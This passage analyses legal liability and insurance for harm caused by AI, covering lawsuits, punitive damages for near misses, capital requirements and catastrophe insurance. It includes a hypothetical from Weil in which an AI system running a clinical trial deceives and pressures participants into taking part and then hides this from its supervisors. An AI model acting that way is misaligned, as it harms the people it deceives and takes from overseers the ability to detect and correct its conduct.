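### False statements and Section 230

People and companies have also sued over false statements that AI systems made about them. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that OpenAI had warned users about errors, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google, may have a stronger claim for damages. It says it lost customers after Google's AI summaries wrongly stated that the state's attorney general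 was suing it.

These suits raise the question of whose words a chatbot produces. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protects a social network when a user posts a lie, but it probably doesn't protect a company whose model composes a new one, because the law doesn't protect anyone who helped create the content. The company would have a better argument if its model only quoted another website accurately.

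Companies can also invoke the constitutional right to free speech, as Character Technologies did. That defence is hard to combine with Section 230, because the company would be claiming the chatbot's words as its own speech while also attributing them to someone else. Plaintiffs try to avoid both defences by challenging the chatbot's design, such as a memory that encourages dependence or the lack of an automatic stop, but the design is hard to separate from the words.

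### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let victims sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A business that uses someone else's system could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The federal and state governments could sue too, and states could keep stricter laws.

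The bill would settle whether AI is a product, which plaintiffs now have to argue state by state, but it would leave open how safe a model has to be. It lacks the EU's presumptions, although American plaintiffs need them less because they can demand documents and question employees before trial. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, and Durbin is leaving the Senate.

### What lawsuits do well and badly

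Litigation can bring out information that a company would never publish. When tobacco companies settled with Minnesota in 1998, they had to open tens of millions of pages of internal documents to the public. Those files showed what the industry had known about its products and helped researchers and regulators for years. Lawyers in other countries can use documents that become public in an American case. But these benefits depend on the terms of the settlement. The Character.AI families settled privately, and may have had good reasons to, but as a result other parents learned little.

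A suit can also change a product before any verdict. Thubron attributes several of OpenAI's changes, including a ban on discussing suicide with users under 18, to the Raine case. But OpenAI relaxed some mental-health restrictions a month later. Bad publicity probably mattered as well, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of damages contributed. The Raines could sue without waiting for an agency to recognise the danger, and they chose which failures to put before the court.

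Despite these advantages, courts are slow and inconsistent. Participants in the RAND discussion praised judges' ability to consider each case on its facts, but worried that judges often lack technical expertise and that courts in different states could reach different answers. The ChatGPT cases centre on GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. A verdict about its design could still influence later models, but companies will have made many decisions about those models by then.

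It is also uncertain how much product liability improves safety. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argue that, for widely sold products, regulation and the fear of losing customers already give makers much of the incentive to make products safe, so the extra benefit of lawsuits may not justify their cost. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents involving small American aircraft fell after the planes turned 18, the age at which their makers become immune from most suits, apparently because pilots and owners took more care. This suggests that liability can reduce safety when users can prevent the harm themselves, but it is little evidence about people like the patient or Suzanne Adams, who could neither choose nor control the product.

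Lawsuits are least effective against harm that is spread thinly across many people. If a faulty agent costs a million people $20 each, the total is $20m, but no individual would hire a lawyer over $20. A class action can combine the claims, and every EU country must now offer consumers some form of collective suit. In the United States, however, many companies' terms require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator.

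## Liability when the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Lawsuits also work badly when a single accident does more harm than the company can pay for. A court could award $100bn against the developer in the running example, but the victims would collect at most the $10bn it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this limit affects the care a company takes.

### How bankruptcy weakens the threat

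A company that can pay for any accident chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm it causes. This sum is also the total cost to society. If the company's assets, *A*, are smaller than *h*, it can lose at most *A*, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* and spends too little on care.

Without the $50m precaution, the developer expects to lose 0.2% of $10bn, or $20m a year. With it, the expected loss falls to $10m. The developer therefore declines to spend $50m to save $10m, even though the precaution would prevent $100m of expected harm. The saving would cover the cost only if the developer had assets of at least $50bn.

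Trout notes a small effect in the other direction. If a company goes bankrupt, victims can't collect the money it spent on safety, so they in effect bear part of the cost. Here their share is 0.1% of $50m, or $50,000 a year, which is far too little to change the decision.

Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one would cost the company nothing more. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1tn that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1tn in one case and $5tn in the other. If the release that risks the larger disaster is more profitable, and the company is liable however careful it is, it has no financial reason to choose the safer one.

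If an accident would leave no court to award damages, the threat of damages also gives managers no reason to avoid it beyond their personal ones. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. If so, ordinary damages give companies no reason to prevent most of that harm.

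### Why strict liability can deter less

Strict liability can deter a developer less than a negligence rule would if the developer cannot absorb the losses it causes. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures drafted by the Future of Life Institute, would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill's rationale is that victims and the businesses that use a model cannot absorb or insure losses on that scale, but developers may not be able to absorb them either.

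The precaution halves the developer's expected loss under strict liability but removes it entirely under negligence, because a careful company then owes nothing. The saving is therefore 0.2% of the company's assets instead of 0.1%, so a company would take the precaution if it had $25bn, compared with $50bn under strict liability. Negligence reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, since the developer in the example has $10bn and would decline the precaution under either rule.

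This advantage depends on the company believing that a jury would clear it after a $100bn accident. Ramakrishnan thinks even a modest chance of being cleared matters when the company's survival is at stake. He adds that a negligence rule gives the company's lawyers a stronger case for good testing, because they can tell its leaders it might save the business. But victims of a careful company would then get nothing, whereas strict liability would at least give them $10bn to share.

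Weil favours strict liability partly because some dangerous behaviour may emerge in ways that no known precaution would prevent, so a court could not find that anyone had been careless. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use.

### Punitive damages for near misses

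Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a company is liable for a small accident that suggests a much larger one could have happened, the court would add punitive damages, a payment beyond compensation, to cover the risk of harm too large for the company to pay for afterward.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It deceives and pressures people into taking part, then hides this from its supervisors. 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, so compensation comes to $10m. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn. That is an expected harm of $2bn, so each of the 100 receives another $20m.

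In Weil's example, the court awards the whole expected harm in one lawsuit. But when a company decides whether to deploy a system, it does not know whether a warning accident will happen. If the chance is only 2%, a $2bn award has an expected cost of $40m. To make the company bear the full risk in advance, the court has to set the award at the expected harm divided by the chance of a warning accident.

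In the running example, the company cannot pay $90bn of the $100bn in harm. At a 0.2% yearly chance, the expected unpaid harm is $180m a year. If warning accidents that do $100m of harm have a 2% yearly chance, the punitive damages for each must be $180m ÷ 0.02, or $9bn. The table assumes that the precaution halves the risk of both kinds of accident.

| What the company may pay | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
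|---|---|---|---|
| All its assets, $10bn, after a catastrophe | $20m | $10m | $10m |
| Compensation of $100m after a warning accident | $2m | $1m | $1m |
| Punitive damages of $9bn after a warning accident | $180m | $90m | $90m |
| Total | $202m | $101m | $101m |

The precaution now saves the company $101m and costs $50m, so the company accepts it. The court doesn't need to get the award exactly right, because any award above $3.9bn would justify this precaution, although a more expensive one might need the full amount.

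### Where the remedy fails

The calculation assumes that the precaution prevents both warning accidents and catastrophes. If it prevents only catastrophes and the award stays at $9bn, the company's saving falls to $10m and it doesn't take the precaution. A well-informed court could fix this by halving the award for a company that had taken the precaution, but it would have to recognise that the precaution had made a catastrophe less likely even though an accident had just happened.

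The opposite mismatch is more worrying. A developer could spend $50m on a filter that stops half the small, embarrassing accidents but does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. With the award at $9bn, the filter would save the developer $91m. Weil acknowledges this danger, and would make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together. He would allow it only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident also reduce the risk of the large one. He also concedes that the remedy would do little to prevent catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

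Punitive damages can charge the company the full amount only if warnings are fairly common. If the yearly chance of a warning were 1%, the punitive damages for each one would have to be $18bn, which is more than the company owns. With these numbers, the chance has to be at least about 1.8%. Below that, the company could not pay the punitive damages in full either.

The court also has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would be $900m and the company would not take the precaution. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. That is an advantage over a regulator, who must decide beforehand. But a jury that has just heard about an alarming accident may exaggerate what could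 have followed, and the two sides' experts could give estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that few victims of AI could prove either. State courts or legislatures could relax that rule, but the Constitution would still limit the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Weil's remedy needs a ratio of 90 to 1 in the running example and 200 to 1 in the clinical trial. If the ratio were capped at nine to one, the precaution would save the developer only $20m, so the developer would not take it.

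Weil points out that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10m in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But the Court looked mainly at what the scheme could have cost the company that sued. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe. A legislature might avoid the ratio test by making the extra payment a civil penalty owed to the state, although the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply. Most European legal systems do not award punitive damages.

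The size of the award also gives a company a strong financial incentive to hide a warning accident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but a company facing a $9bn award might have kept quiet. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst side effects of liability, since society depends on developers to discover and report the risks of their own models. He suggests extra damages for a company that failed to investigate or disclose an accident, which would help if the truth came out.

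A large award can also make the company more dangerous. After paying $9.1bn, the developer would have $900m left, and its expected saving from the precaution would fall below $10m a year. Ramakrishnan warns that a company in this position might "gamble for resurrection" by racing ahead with risky projects that could earn enough to save it. A court or regulator would need to supervise the company after a warning accident, because the award would have weakened its incentive to take precautions.

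### Tort law at the centre or in the gaps

Weil's essay replies to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who would choose regulation over tort law, the law of civil claims for harm, if they could have only one. Their paper argues that lawsuits can fill the gap until regulation arrives and usefully supplement it afterwards. Courts can adapt to new facts and are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, but they act slowly and cannot make a company care about losses beyond its assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that the companies most eager to release models will be those that most underestimate the danger, since damages do little to deter a company that believes it will never have to pay them.

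Weil argues that liability makes developers pay directly for the risks they impose on strangers. Regulators can require known safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A company that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to look for better methods, and Weil thinks strict liability gives it a stronger reason than negligence does. He wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance to avoid waiting years for court rulings.

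According to an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), liability also works when people disagree about how large the risks are, because companies pay for the injuries that actually occur. This is a strong argument for using liability when companies can afford the damages. It does not apply to Weil's punitive damages, which depend on a court's estimate of a catastrophe that did not occur, so for the largest risks courts need much the same knowledge as regulators.

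The two sides are closer than their articles' titles suggest. Weil would let legislatures require developers of dangerous models to carry insurance or hold enough capital to insure themselves. A developer that could do neither would not be allowed to deploy. He admits that this is partly regulation before the fact, and it works much like a licence condition. He also accepts that some direct rules may be necessary for open-weight models and to protect against hackers working for foreign governments.

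Weil concedes that liability cannot solve the public-goods problem, and this is an important limit. Suppose five developers all face the risk in the running example, and all can pay in full. A $200m research project would halve the risk for all five, preventing $500m of expected harm a year. Each developer would save only $100m in the first year, so none would fund the project alone if it wanted to recover the cost within that year. Even perfect liability would leave the research undone unless the companies shared the cost or the government paid it.

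In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in a newspaper article, *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and that independent experts needed legal power to check developers' work before anyone got hurt. His later view is stronger for the largest risks, because a legal requirement does not weaken when the harm exceeds a company's assets.

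### Capital, owners and rivals

Several other remedies try to put more money at risk. The simplest is to require minimum capital. If the developer had to hold $50bn before running its model, the precaution would pay for itself even under strict liability. In general, the required capital is the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, so a $90m precaution with the same effect would require $90bn.

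Texas tried a small version of this with oil and gas wells, whose owners sometimes went bankrupt and left the pollution to the state. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that about 6% of producers left the market when the state required them to post a bond covering clean-up costs. They were mostly small companies and tended to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply, while the largest producers pumped as much oil as before. This is good evidence that financial requirements can work, but well owners knew roughly what a clean-up would cost, and AI developers have no comparable estimate for a catastrophe.

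A requirement of $50bn would also exclude nearly every start-up, including careful ones. The law would have to require cash, government bonds or a guarantee from someone else, because a developer's own shares would be worthless just when the victims needed the money. That is one reason to consider compulsory insurance. Trout reports that economic theory may favour capital requirements where a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance where it mainly controls the accident's size.

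The law could instead make the owners liable. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and a parent company is rarely responsible for its subsidiary's debts. A large company can therefore limit its liability by putting dangerous work in a small subsidiary. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), found that many small companies had entered hazardous American industries, apparently to avoid liability. In the running example, making a parent company liable for the damages its subsidiary can't pay would restore the full $100m saving, provided the parent has at least $90bn of its own.

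Ordinary shareholders are a harder case. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay any unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings. Someone with 1% of the developer would owe $900m after the $100bn accident. But small investors cannot supervise a laboratory, and the shares might end up with people who had little money or lived where no court could reach them.

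Directors and executives have more control. Ramakrishnan suggests making them personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent experts to investigate its risks, or had left out a safeguard that a comparable developer used. An executive could not pay $100bn, but might give up a little company profit to avoid personal ruin. The incentive would be weaker for a founder who owned much of the company, and so would bear much of the cost of precautions. Companies also usually cover their directors' legal losses, so an opinion article in Common Dreams calls for a form of liability that neither the company nor its insurers could pay on an executive's behalf.

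In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making developers collectively liable for catastrophic damages so that they monitor one another. Suppose five developers have $10bn each, and the other four must pay what the responsible one cannot. Victims could then collect $50bn instead of $10bn. The responsible company would still save only $10m by taking the precaution, but each rival would also save $10m. Their combined savings would be $50m, equal to the cost of the precaution, so with a sixth developer the savings would exceed the cost.

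That gain matters only if rivals can act against a careless company. They might have better technical judgement than a government inspector, but they would also need access to the company's internal tests and some way to punish it, such as expelling it from a body it needs to belong to. Competition law could restrict how much information they shared. A careful developer could also be bankrupted by a rival's catastrophe. If all five companies ran the 0.2% risk, its yearly chance of bankruptcy would rise to about 1%, most of it outside its control. Congress could limit each rival's share, as it does for the levies that American nuclear operators pay after an accident, but a lower limit would give rivals less reason to monitor each other.

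### What trillion-dollar valuations change

The largest developers are now worth far more than the one in the running example. In 2025 Trout thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20bn liability, but he was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $300bn and $60bn. By late 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation near $2tn, according to press reports cited in the Common Dreams article. If such a company had to pay for a $100bn accident in full, the precaution would save it $100m a year and it would have a clear reason to accept.

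A high valuation does more to deter harm than to compensate victims, however. It reflects the future profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could drive away the customers and staff on whom those profits depend. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518bn to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. In a bankruptcy, unpaid suppliers would compete with the victims, and lenders with a claim on particular assets would usually be paid first. The owners could therefore lose nearly everything while the victims received only part of what they were owed.

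Even the deterrence may be weaker than you would expect from the numbers. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash. He thinks the race for a huge market distorts their decisions more than the limit on what they can lose does. A higher valuation gives a company more to lose, but it also makes each month of delay more expensive, so a precaution that slows development may look worse to a $2tn company than to a $10bn one.

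The harm can also exceed any company's value. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16tn. If a model helped someone start a pandemic on that scale, a developer worth $2tn could pay at most an eighth of the damages. Smaller developers would be unable to pay for even much more ordinary disasters, and some of them can copy the leaders' most dangerous capabilities within a year or two.

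## Insurance

Insurance can let a developer compensate victims for more harm than its own assets would cover, because an insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays for the few that have accidents. Insurers lose money when careless customers cause accidents, so they have a reason to inspect customers beforehand. Scholars disagree about how much insurers do to reduce carelessness.

### From application to claim

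In the medicines example, a start-up sold the AI agent that changed a pharmacy's records and put a patient in hospital. Suppose the start-up had applied for $5m of liability cover. Its application would have described what the agent does, which actions it can take without a person's approval and what had gone wrong before. An underwriter, the person who decides whether an insurer should accept a customer and on what terms, would then have assessed the risk, perhaps with the help of specialists who tested the agent. The underwriter could have refused, or offered cover at a price with three parts:

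premium = expected loss + costs + margin for uncertainty

If the underwriter estimated a 1% yearly chance of a claim for the full $5m, the expected loss would be $50,000. Selling the policy and handling claims might cost $20,000. A margin of $30,000 would allow for a mistaken estimate and pay investors for the capital that backs the policy. The premium would then be $100,000, or 2% of the maximum payout. Trout puts the usual price of this type of policy, which covers technology companies' errors, at 0.3% to 3%.

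The maximum payout is called the limit, and a policy usually has one limit for each claim and another for the whole year. If a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, a company with a $5m limit per claim gets at most $5m, because the lawsuits all come from one error and so count as one claim. The policy may have a deductible, an amount the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. Exclusions are causes of loss that the policy doesn't cover, such as war or deliberate wrongdoing.

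When the patient sues, the start-up notifies its insurer, which investigates, usually hires the defence lawyers and negotiates any settlement. The insurer may refuse to pay if an exclusion applies or if the start-up lied in its application.

Insurers buy insurance too, called reinsurance. The start-up's insurer might keep the first $1m of any claim and pay a reinsurer to take on the other $4m. Reinsurers spread losses across countries and industries, so a hurricane in Florida need not bankrupt the insurers there. Spreading losses works less well when they strike everywhere at once.

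### Why AI is hard to insure

Underwriters normally estimate future claims from past ones, but AI has few past claims to study. Insurers had the same problem when they began to cover cyberattacks. LawAI attributes that shortage of data partly to the law, which required companies to report breaches of personal data but historically not most other cyber incidents. AI also changes so quickly that claims involving last year's models may be a poor guide to this year's. Unsettled law makes liability hard to price too. No American jury, for example, has decided whether a chatbot maker is liable for a user's suicide.

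Correlated losses, in which one cause produces many claims at once, are a separate problem that better data would not solve. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a $1m claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, and $20m will nearly always cover them. If instead all 1,000 businesses use the same model and the claims come from a single fault in it, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1bn and otherwise owes nothing.

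Both insurers have an expected loss of $10m a year, but the second needs 50 times as much money in reserve. If investors want a 5% annual return on its $1bn reserve, that alone adds $50m a year to premiums. Adding customers makes the first insurer's results steadier, but for the second it only increases the loss in the worst year.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, draws the same distinction in AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

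### The market in late 2026

Most AI cover is accidental, because it comes from policies that never mention AI but may still pay for harm that AI causes. The industry calls this "silent" cover, and Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story. In *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), the law firm Jones Day advises policyholders that a general liability policy may cover a crash by a self-driving vehicle, and an employment policy may cover discrimination by a hiring tool.

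Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In January 2026 a subsidiary of Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for the last of these, and the third applies to injuries and damage from products and completed work. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

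These exclusions could determine whether the patient in the medicines example gets paid. The transport company that used the agent probably has general liability insurance, which normally covers bodily injury to strangers. If its insurer had adopted the widest exclusion, the company would have to pay her itself. The start-up's policy for technology errors might not pay either, because such policies often exclude bodily injury.

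It is unclear how many insurers will use the wording. AIG and Chubb can, but AIG told a state regulator that it had no plans to use the exclusions immediately. Some insurers have written broader exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes an "absolute" exclusion from Berkley for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Wording that broad might exclude a claim because an employee used predictive text, but it could also work against the insurer, since American courts usually interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard.

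Other insurers now explicitly cover some AI losses, an approach the industry calls affirmative cover, which appeared early in cyber policies. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that covers security failures caused by AI and payments that criminals obtain with deepfakes. AXA XL offered an extension that covers, among other things, attacks that corrupt the data a company uses to train its own model. These additions mostly help businesses that use or adapt AI and do little for other people injured by an AI system.

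The specialist policies are small compared with the largest risks. Munich Re, a reinsurer, told the Journal that it covers errors by AI models up to $50m, which is 0.05% of the $100bn accident in the running example. Newer firms include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also writes the AIUC-1 standard, and Testudo, a British insurer. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, says the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover that "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". AIUC's co-founder, Rune Kvist, also warns of gaps in insurance. Both men sell cover, so they gain if companies worry about lacking it. But the shortage appears to be real, because brokers who place ordinary policies describe it too.

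Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. The head of its insurance business, Nick Studer, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, called for a more nuanced approach in October, according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Marsh is not neutral either, because it negotiates for the customers who would lose cover and earns money from arranging it.

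Marsh has a good argument on compensation, since victims of a small company may depend on its insurance. But silent cover is bad for prevention. An insurer that has not noticed a risk does not charge for it or ask about safeguards, so a careless customer pays the same as a careful one. Exclusions can improve safety if customers then buy a separate policy priced for AI. If they go without, nobody checks their safeguards and victims are worse off. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns that most businesses have not checked whether their policies still cover AI.

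### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as private regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). As Trout summarises it, an insurer does much of what a regulator does, because it must estimate harm and work out which precautions are worthwhile. It can charge careful customers less, inspect them, require certain safeguards and refuse claims from customers who break the terms. Once it has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Insurers have also paid for safety research, such as the crash ratings funded by American car insurers, who also lobbied for compulsory airbags.

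Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They point out that competition can discourage insurers from investing in prevention. If one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the factory a lower premium the next year. Insurers may also underprice policies to win customers, or settle for paperwork that does not reduce the risk.

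Research on older forms of insurance supports both sides. One success involved underground fuel tanks, which can leak into drinking water. Many American states ran funds that paid to clean up leaks and charged owners about the same whatever the condition of their tanks. When Michigan closed its fund in the 1990s, owners had to buy private insurance priced according to their tanks' condition. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years.

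A second success comes from car insurers that offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) that drivers who volunteered became about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them. This improvement is separate from the fact that safer drivers were more likely to volunteer.

Car insurance has also made roads more dangerous. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, found that when American states made insurance compulsory, more drivers bought it and road deaths rose as a result. Insured drivers apparently took less care because they had less to lose. Most insurers at the time could not observe how their customers drove, so they could not reward caution directly.

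The other failure is more worrying for AI. After a cyberattack, some insurers supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, so that a later plaintiff cannot use them as evidence of negligence. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that this lowers the risk of liability but raises the risk of harm, because the company doesn't learn what went wrong. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in and publish a report, which a liability insurer might well have advised against.

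Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw further lessons from cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to Trout, they argue that cyber insurers base premiums mainly on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry, and that AI insurers will struggle even more to measure how careful each developer is. They also expect AI insurers to respond to the largest risks with high prices and many exclusions.

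Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan many customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and commonly require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to spread that safeguard. But multi-factor authentication was already well known, and an insurer can easily check whether a customer uses it. Nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a frontier model will stay within its instructions.

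### What the insurer's price does to the precaution

The tanks and the car devices worked because the premium depended on what the customer did. The running example shows how much this matters. Suppose the law requires the developer to carry $60bn of cover and caps its liability at that amount, so its own $10bn is no longer at risk. The table counts only the expected loss and leaves out the insurer's costs and margin.

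| Policy | Yearly premium without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60bn, priced to risk | $120m | $60m | $60m |
| $60bn, flat premium | $120m | $120m | $0 |
| $50m, priced to risk | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The $50m precaution lowers the premium on $60bn of cover by enough to recoup its cost if the insurer prices the cover to risk, but it saves the developer nothing if the premium is flat. Without insurance, the precaution would save the developer $10m a year by protecting its own assets, so flat-rate insurance makes the developer less careful than having no insurance. Economists call this moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will bear the loss.

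A deductible can restore part of the incentive. If the developer had to pay the first $5bn of any accident, the precaution would save it $5m a year even with a flat premium. But the deductible would have to be $50bn to justify the precaution, and the developer has only $10bn.

The $50m policy matches the largest that Munich Re offers for AI errors. It causes little moral hazard because it leaves the developer's own assets at risk, but taking the precaution would lower the premium by only a thousandth of what the precaution costs. The insurer could not make the precaution a condition of cover either, because no developer would spend $50m a year to keep a $50m policy.

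Insurance could encourage smaller precautions. A start-up that pays $100,000 for $5m of cover might spend $20,000 on better tests to halve its premium. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends that insurers link premiums to safety standards and certification, which could work well at this scale. The policies on sale in 2026 are therefore more likely to improve everyday AI products than to prevent a catastrophe.

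### Trout's two-step framework

Trout tries to determine when insurance reduces harm on balance. He first asks how far a company's existing incentives fall short, because if customers, courts and the company's own interest already make it careful enough, insurance can only add moral hazard. His case for insurance in frontier AI therefore rests on catastrophes that harm third parties.

The second step is to ask whether insurers will do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create. The table lists his main conditions.

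| Condition | When insurers prevent more harm | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | There are a few large ones, so inspecting each is worth the expense | A handful of developers |
| Size of policy | The insurer could lose more than about $100m on one customer | Specialist policies are mostly smaller |
| Type of harm | Harm appears quickly and does not come from criminals | Mixed, since models could help attackers |
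| Insurer | It specialises in the industry or belongs to its customers | Small specialists, none owned by developers |
| Competition | One insurer covers most of the industry, so rivals can't take the benefit of its safety research | Several firms compete |
| Law | Liability is clear and strict, so hiding evidence helps less | Largely unsettled |

The last condition matters because negligence cases often depend on what other companies do. An insurer that covers the whole industry could therefore keep claims down by keeping standards low, and might avoid research that showed its customers could do better. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

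Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which would gain if governments came to rely on insurers. He says he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not pay for it. His framework implies that insurers in the existing market will do little about catastrophes if left alone. It also narrows the dispute, since Trout reads even Abraham and Schwarcz as accepting that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses.

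### A broad mandate or a deep one

Trout concludes that frontier developers will not buy enough catastrophe insurance unless the law requires it, and that a badly designed law could be nearly useless. He compares two designs for such a law.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
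| What it covers | Many harms, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the failure of power grids |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add them freely | Insurers can't exclude the named catastrophes |
| Who may provide it | Almost anyone, including the developer's own subsidiary | An outside insurer with a high financial rating |

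Trout expects that under the broad mandate, several insurers would compete for the new customers. They would charge roughly what their rivals charge, wait for claims to learn whether the price was right, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The mandate might help victims of everyday accidents, since more small companies would have the money to pay them, but it would do little about the risks that worry Trout most.

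Hardly any insurers sell the cover that the narrow mandate would require. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that cover much above $500m would be unavailable. He therefore wants the developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers, like the one American nuclear operators have for some of their risks. If the developers refused, the government could make ordinary insurers offer the cover through a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

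A mutual should be able to borrow engineers from its members and share with all of them the results of safety research that no single company would fund. Its members would also have a reason to monitor one another, as under Friedman's plan for shared liability. Trout expects a mutual to prevent more harm than a pool and notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers succeeding as regulators involve mutuals.

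At the fair price, the precaution in the running example would lower the premium on $2bn of cover by only $2m a year, so the insurer would have to require the precaution. The mandate would give the insurer that power, because a developer without cover could not operate legally.

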